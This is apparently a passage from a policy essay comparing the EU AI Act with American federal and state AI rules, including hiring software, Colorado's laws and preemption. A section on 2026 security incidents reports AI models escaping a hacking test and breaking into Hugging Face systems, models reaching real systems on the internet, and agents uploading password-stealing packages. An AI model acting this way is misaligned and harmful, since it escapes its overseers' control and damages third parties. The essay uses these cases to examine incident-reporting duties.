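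| Bias that no applicant suspects | The vendor's tests may find it | Likely to go unnoticed |
| A fixed age limit that a person wrote into the software | Probably outside the Act, since the software infers nothing | Covered |
| A vendor that tests carelessly | May pass its own check | Gains no protection from that check |
| Remedy for the applicant | An explanation, but no compensation | Possibly back pay or a job |

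Europe also has discrimination law, which offers a remedy after harm, and the Act adds a check before sale. The American system relies almost entirely on remedies after harm, which are a poor way to find bias that outsiders can't see.

The European check may still not work. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools, but lets them judge whether their tool is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may have had no tool to audit, but neither the researchers nor applicants could tell. Vendors under the AI Act will have similar discretion to decide whether their programs are exempt, although they must register that decision.

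### The security incidents of 2026

Lawsuits are even less adequate when one failure could do great damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents in which models being tested reached real systems on the internet.

Writing for Cato in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) responded that these events justified better tests but not a pause in development. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, people had given the models internet access by mistake. He accepted that the OpenAI case was a more serious loss of control, but argued that defenders learned from it and need the strongest models to stay ahead of attackers. This is a reasonable argument against a pause, but not against safety duties, which exist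 largely because people make mistakes.

A month later, Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better solutions, which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. The incidents are consistent with her title, since nothing close to a global catastrophe occurred, but they make loss of control less speculative than it was when she limited advance rules to harms that are "certain or highly likely". They also raise the question of whether a developer should have to tell anyone when a test goes wrong, which her choice between balance and shutdown does not address.

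European law requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but it is unclear which incidents this covers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the Act may not have required this. It defines a "serious incident" by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the main model in this incident. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some designed to steal passwords.

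California's law, SB 53, is narrower still. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Another category of reportable incident requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI recommends that California require reports of escapes and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not harm follows. As the laws are now worded, the EU can more plausibly compel disclosure, mainly because the Commission interprets its own law broadly.

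In her 2024 statement, Huddleston opposed transparency mandates partly because they could expose trade secrets and give officials a way to pressure companies. She also expected many companies to be open without a mandate. Reporting confidentially to a regulator reduces the risk to trade secrets, but not the risk of official pressure. The unreported incident in May suggests that voluntary disclosure is incomplete.

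*Radical Optionality*, a governance proposal from LawAI, concedes that governments have often struggled to regulate new technology in ways that do more good than harm, but argues that some policies would improve safety without hindering innovation much. Incident reporting is a plausible example, because a developer investigating a break-in has to write most of the report anyway. A start-up that must spend €200,000 on procedures before it sells its first hiring program faces a much heavier burden.

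## Would European rules reach America?

European rules could reach Americans if companies applied them everywhere or if American lawmakers copied them. Cato was worried about this early, and held an online forum on the Brussels effect in the summer of 2023. A podcast listing on LanguaTalk dates the recording to 24 August. The speakers were Evelyn Aswad, a University of Oklahoma law professor who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, and Matthew Sinclair, an economist and technology consultant. Cato's description of the event, *The Brussels Effect*, lists speech, privacy and competition as the areas in which European and British policy was changing how American companies behave. AI is not among them, and the further reading posted with the recording concerns Britain's Online Safety Bill and children's safety online.

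A separate event on AI followed about three weeks later, which Cato advertised in *Who's Leading on AI Policy?*. One of the panellists wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) that the topics included the Brussels effect on American AI policy and how the AI Act would work in practice.

Huddleston's later complaints about Europe often concerned other laws. In October 2025 she said that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which deal with competition and online content, were "largely targeting American companies", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *European Tech Regulations Pose Threat to American Innovation, Warn Experts* (2025). Those laws can cost an American company a lot of money in Europe without changing anything for its customers in the United States.

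### What companies do outside Europe

A company that has built a compliant product for Europe has to decide whether to sell the same product elsewhere. Suppose a vendor of hiring software would pay €60,000 a year to maintain a separate American version, and €5,000 to put each American model through the European checks. With five American models, the checks cost €25,000, so the vendor saves money by following the European rules everywhere. With thirty models, they cost €150,000, and keeping two versions is cheaper.

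Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the best-known forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, based on the first draft of the Act. They thought companies would apply parts of it outside the EU, especially large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Splitting a product is expensive if the two versions have to diverge early in development. They thought this was likely to happen with medical devices and some software for managing workers, but unlikely with credit scoring because its markets are more regional. They also expected some duties, such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, to spread more readily than others.

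Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the Act was final, predicts a more limited effect. It distinguishes AI built into an international platform from software that a vendor adapts to each customer. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from one worldwide network, so changing them only for Europeans would be difficult. A vendor that builds a separate CV-screening model for each employer, job and language can easily treat its European models differently. It might keep logs everywhere, since logging costs little once the code exists, but skip the more expensive human oversight and quality management outside Europe.

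Brookings also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, because a small notice costs almost nothing. This would be a real Brussels effect, but it would not worry Cato much.

Companies' behaviour still provides little evidence. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no vendor of hiring software has yet had to choose between selling one compliant version everywhere and making a separate one for Europe. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so they offer better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to follow those rules, while Meta refused. A developer usually sells the same model in Europe and America, so a safety test it runs for the Commission also covers the model that Americans use. But Anthropic and OpenAI published safety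 frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so it is hard to tell how much they would be doing without it.

Others doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for social media and online shopping, partly because many countries now want their own models and control over data. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* gives a reason to expect a stronger effect on digital firms in general. A manufacturer that dislikes European rules can ship its goods to another market, but an online service gains nothing elsewhere by giving up its European users. Neither argument rests on data about how companies apply the AI Act.

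A company can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did with its assistant, in which case Americans get it unchanged. On present evidence, European rules may well affect the large models behind American chatbots, but they will probably not affect most American hiring software unless U.S. lawmakers copy the Act.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado came closest to adopting rules like Europe's when, in May 2024, it became the first state to pass a general law on high-risk AI. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, traces the law's framework to a Connecticut bill, SB 2. The brief mentions a similarity to the European law only once, in the exemption for research and testing before release.

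The two laws nevertheless had a lot in common. Both set duties according to how a system is used, and both covered employment, education, credit and public services. They exempted narrow procedural tasks, required it to be clear to users that they were dealing with a chatbot, and divided duties between developers and deployers. Rice and colleagues compare that division to the one between "controllers" and "processors" in state privacy laws. Those terms come from European privacy law, so some European influence may have reached Colorado years earlier.

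Colorado's law addressed "algorithmic discrimination", whereas the AI Act also covers health, safety and other fundamental rights. The Colorado law banned no type of AI outright, had no special rules for general-purpose models and did not require a conformity assessment before sale. The vendor of a hiring program had to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination and give employers the information they needed to check for it. The law presumed that a vendor had taken reasonable care if it met the law's specific duties, unless the state showed otherwise.

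Colorado was in some ways stricter than Europe on employers, though. They had to assess each high-risk system every year and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had discriminated. A rejected applicant could ask for reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where feasible. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt from the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data.

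Governor Jared Polis signed the law but worried about its effect on innovation and competition. He asked legislators to focus it on intentional discrimination. That change would have left out unintentional bias, the typical problem with hiring software.

The law's supporters wanted to strengthen it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed any further delay and asked that individuals be allowed to sue, because only the attorney general could enforce the law. People in Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights on paper, but those in Illinois can sue, which the EFF argued gives them far more protection. The EFF also objected to the presumption of reasonable care, which it feared would make discrimination harder to prove.

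They got neither change. Colorado first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law never applied to any hiring program.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Vendors must still tell employers about the program's limits, risks and training data. Employers must still notify applicants beforehand and, if the decision is adverse, explain it and offer a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The law is close to Cato's preference for relying on existing law, but it requires employers to give notice even if their programs have never harmed anyone.

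Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. He thought it would reduce jobs and investment in the state and said that existing laws already protected people against discrimination, which is much the same argument as Cato's.

Few countries have copied the Act either. A survey from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington think tank, found that Peru had passed two laws that resemble it and that Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's lost some of its high-risk provisions in the legislature. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it routinely adopts EU market rules. South Korea's law uses European language about risk and transparency, but its largest fine is about €21,000 and it requires no outside audit. Britain, Japan, Australia and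 Singapore have preferred existing law or voluntary guidance.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, though they thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. So far, Cato's fear of direct copying looks exaggerated. Colorado passed a similar law, but it has faced considerable political resistance.

### Preemption and the states

Cato's remedy is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In her four principles, which Cato published in 2023, Huddleston compared this to how some states stop their cities from banning home-sharing services such as Airbnb, or from regulating them so heavily that it amounts to a ban. The cities can still enforce rules on noise and rubbish. Similarly, she argued, Congress could stop states from banning AI or regulating it broadly while letting them decide how their own agencies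 use it. A state could not use that exception to regulate indirectly, for example by refusing to do business with any company that uses AI.

The comparison is more helpful for a state chatbot ban than for hiring rules. States have had their own employment discrimination laws for decades, so a rule against biased screening software could count either as part of the states' traditional role, as a noise ordinance is for a city, or as broad regulation of AI. Preemption also applies only to American governments, so Congress can use it to displace Colorado's law but not to stop a developer from applying a European rule in America.

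The patchwork of state laws Huddleston wanted to prevent is now a practical problem. Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to DLA Piper, Colorado covers software that "materially influences" a decision, while California covers software that substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer in both states has to check its software against both tests. A program that picks the top five applicants for a recruiter would probably fall under Colorado's law, but might not fall under California's if the recruiter seriously considers the other applicants.

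In June 2025 Mittelsteadt argued that a patchwork of state laws harms safety as well as innovation. It could harm safety if safety staff spent their time on overlapping paperwork. For example, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But a developer can limit this burden by writing its report for the shortest deadline and sending much the same text to all three states.

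That summer Congress considered preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The proposal, part of a large budget bill, would have barred states for ten years, later reduced to five, from enforcing most laws that restrict AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Salib (2025), who is sceptical of most AI regulation, made the best reply to the moratorium in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He considered laws against catastrophic risks, such as New York's RAISE Act, which was then a bill. Neither the states nor the federal government had such a law yet. He pointed out that a first law could not create a patchwork, and that other states might copy it. If they passed conflicting laws, Congress could still preempt them later. Preempting them in advance, with no federal law expected soon, would leave Americans with no law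 written to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Salib was right about the copying. New York passed its law, California passed SB 53, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws have similar definitions and duties. His argument is weaker for hiring, because Title VII would have stayed in force under the moratorium.

President Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The order threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflicted with that policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits it with getting several states, including Colorado, to narrow or repeal their laws. The order was at most one cause of Colorado's change, since Governor Polis had already asked for changes when he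 signed the original law. The order did not stop the laws on catastrophic risk in New York, California and Illinois.

### The federal draft of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), invites comments before the bill is formally introduced. Much of the draft follows the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They would also have to tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Every six months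 a licensed outside auditor would check whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. It would therefore affect the three states' laws on catastrophic risk most and leave most rules on hiring software alone, although the Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws mix development with use. Colorado's requirement that vendors document their training data might be hard to classify.

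The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds the draft strikingly similar to the AI Act, because both treat AI like a product that needs a safety check. It calls the American version more onerous, since the Act usually lets vendors check themselves. But it compares the draft mainly with the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, which the draft does not cover. The Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk are a closer match, though the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European one. The American audits would also happen twice a year, not before each release.

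| American measure | Like the AI Act | Unlike the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | Advance duties for high-risk uses | Aimed only at discrimination; no conformity assessment |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Documentation, notice and explanations | No duty to prevent discrimination |
| California's and New York's laws on the largest models | Risk plans and incident reports | No rules for uses such as hiring |
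| Illinois's SB 315 | Risk plans and incident reports | Requires an independent audit |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Risk plans and incident reports | Requires licensed auditors; main provisions expire after three years |
| Failed moratorium and Trump's 2025 order | Nothing of substance | Meant to remove state rules |

Similarity to the EU AI Act doesn't prove that legislators copied it. The federal draft borrows from the states, and legislators worried about the same risks may impose the same duties without having read the European law.

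The Cato Institute received the draft more warmly than its earlier work might suggest. In the Cato post *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress was taking the subject back from the states and the White House. She did not yet judge the details, but she stood by her four principles.

A longer analysis from the Cato Institute later that month was largely favourable. Cato argued that published plans give officials a record they can use after an accident to judge whether the developer was careless. This fits Cato's preference for acting after harm, but it is a change from Huddleston's opposition to transparency mandates in 2024. The draft meets one of her objections by letting developers remove trade secrets before publishing their plans. Cato also thought that independent auditors would make it harder for a government to invent safety problems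 at a company it disliked.

Recent events had made written rules look more attractive. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals, including those living in America, from using its newest models. Complying was so complicated that the company suspended access for everyone. Cato's analysts preferred published requirements to improvised orders like this one. They had a good case, because regulators can act unpredictably even in a country without an AI statute.

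They had doubts about the draft too. Most of its main provisions, including preemption, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which is a short time for a system of licensed auditors. Licensing could also give the industry too much influence over its own supervision. The draft would leave regulation of AI's use to the states, but one state's rules might still spread to others, because companies could adopt California's or New York's everywhere. This would be the de facto Brussels effect with an American state in place of the EU, and American companies would find a state's rules easier to follow than the EU's.

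The consumer group Public Citizen attacked the draft from the other side, objecting in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that it would take power from the states and leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. This objection is weaker than Salib's objection to the moratorium, because the draft would replace the state laws on catastrophic risk with similar federal ones. It would become stronger if Congress kept the preemption but removed the federal duties during negotiations. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

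On 23 July its sponsors introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill's duties, which include audits and incident reports, vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is meant to prevent a patchwork of rules, as Huddleston had asked in 2023, but it would do so by imposing duties in advance on the companies that build the most powerful models.
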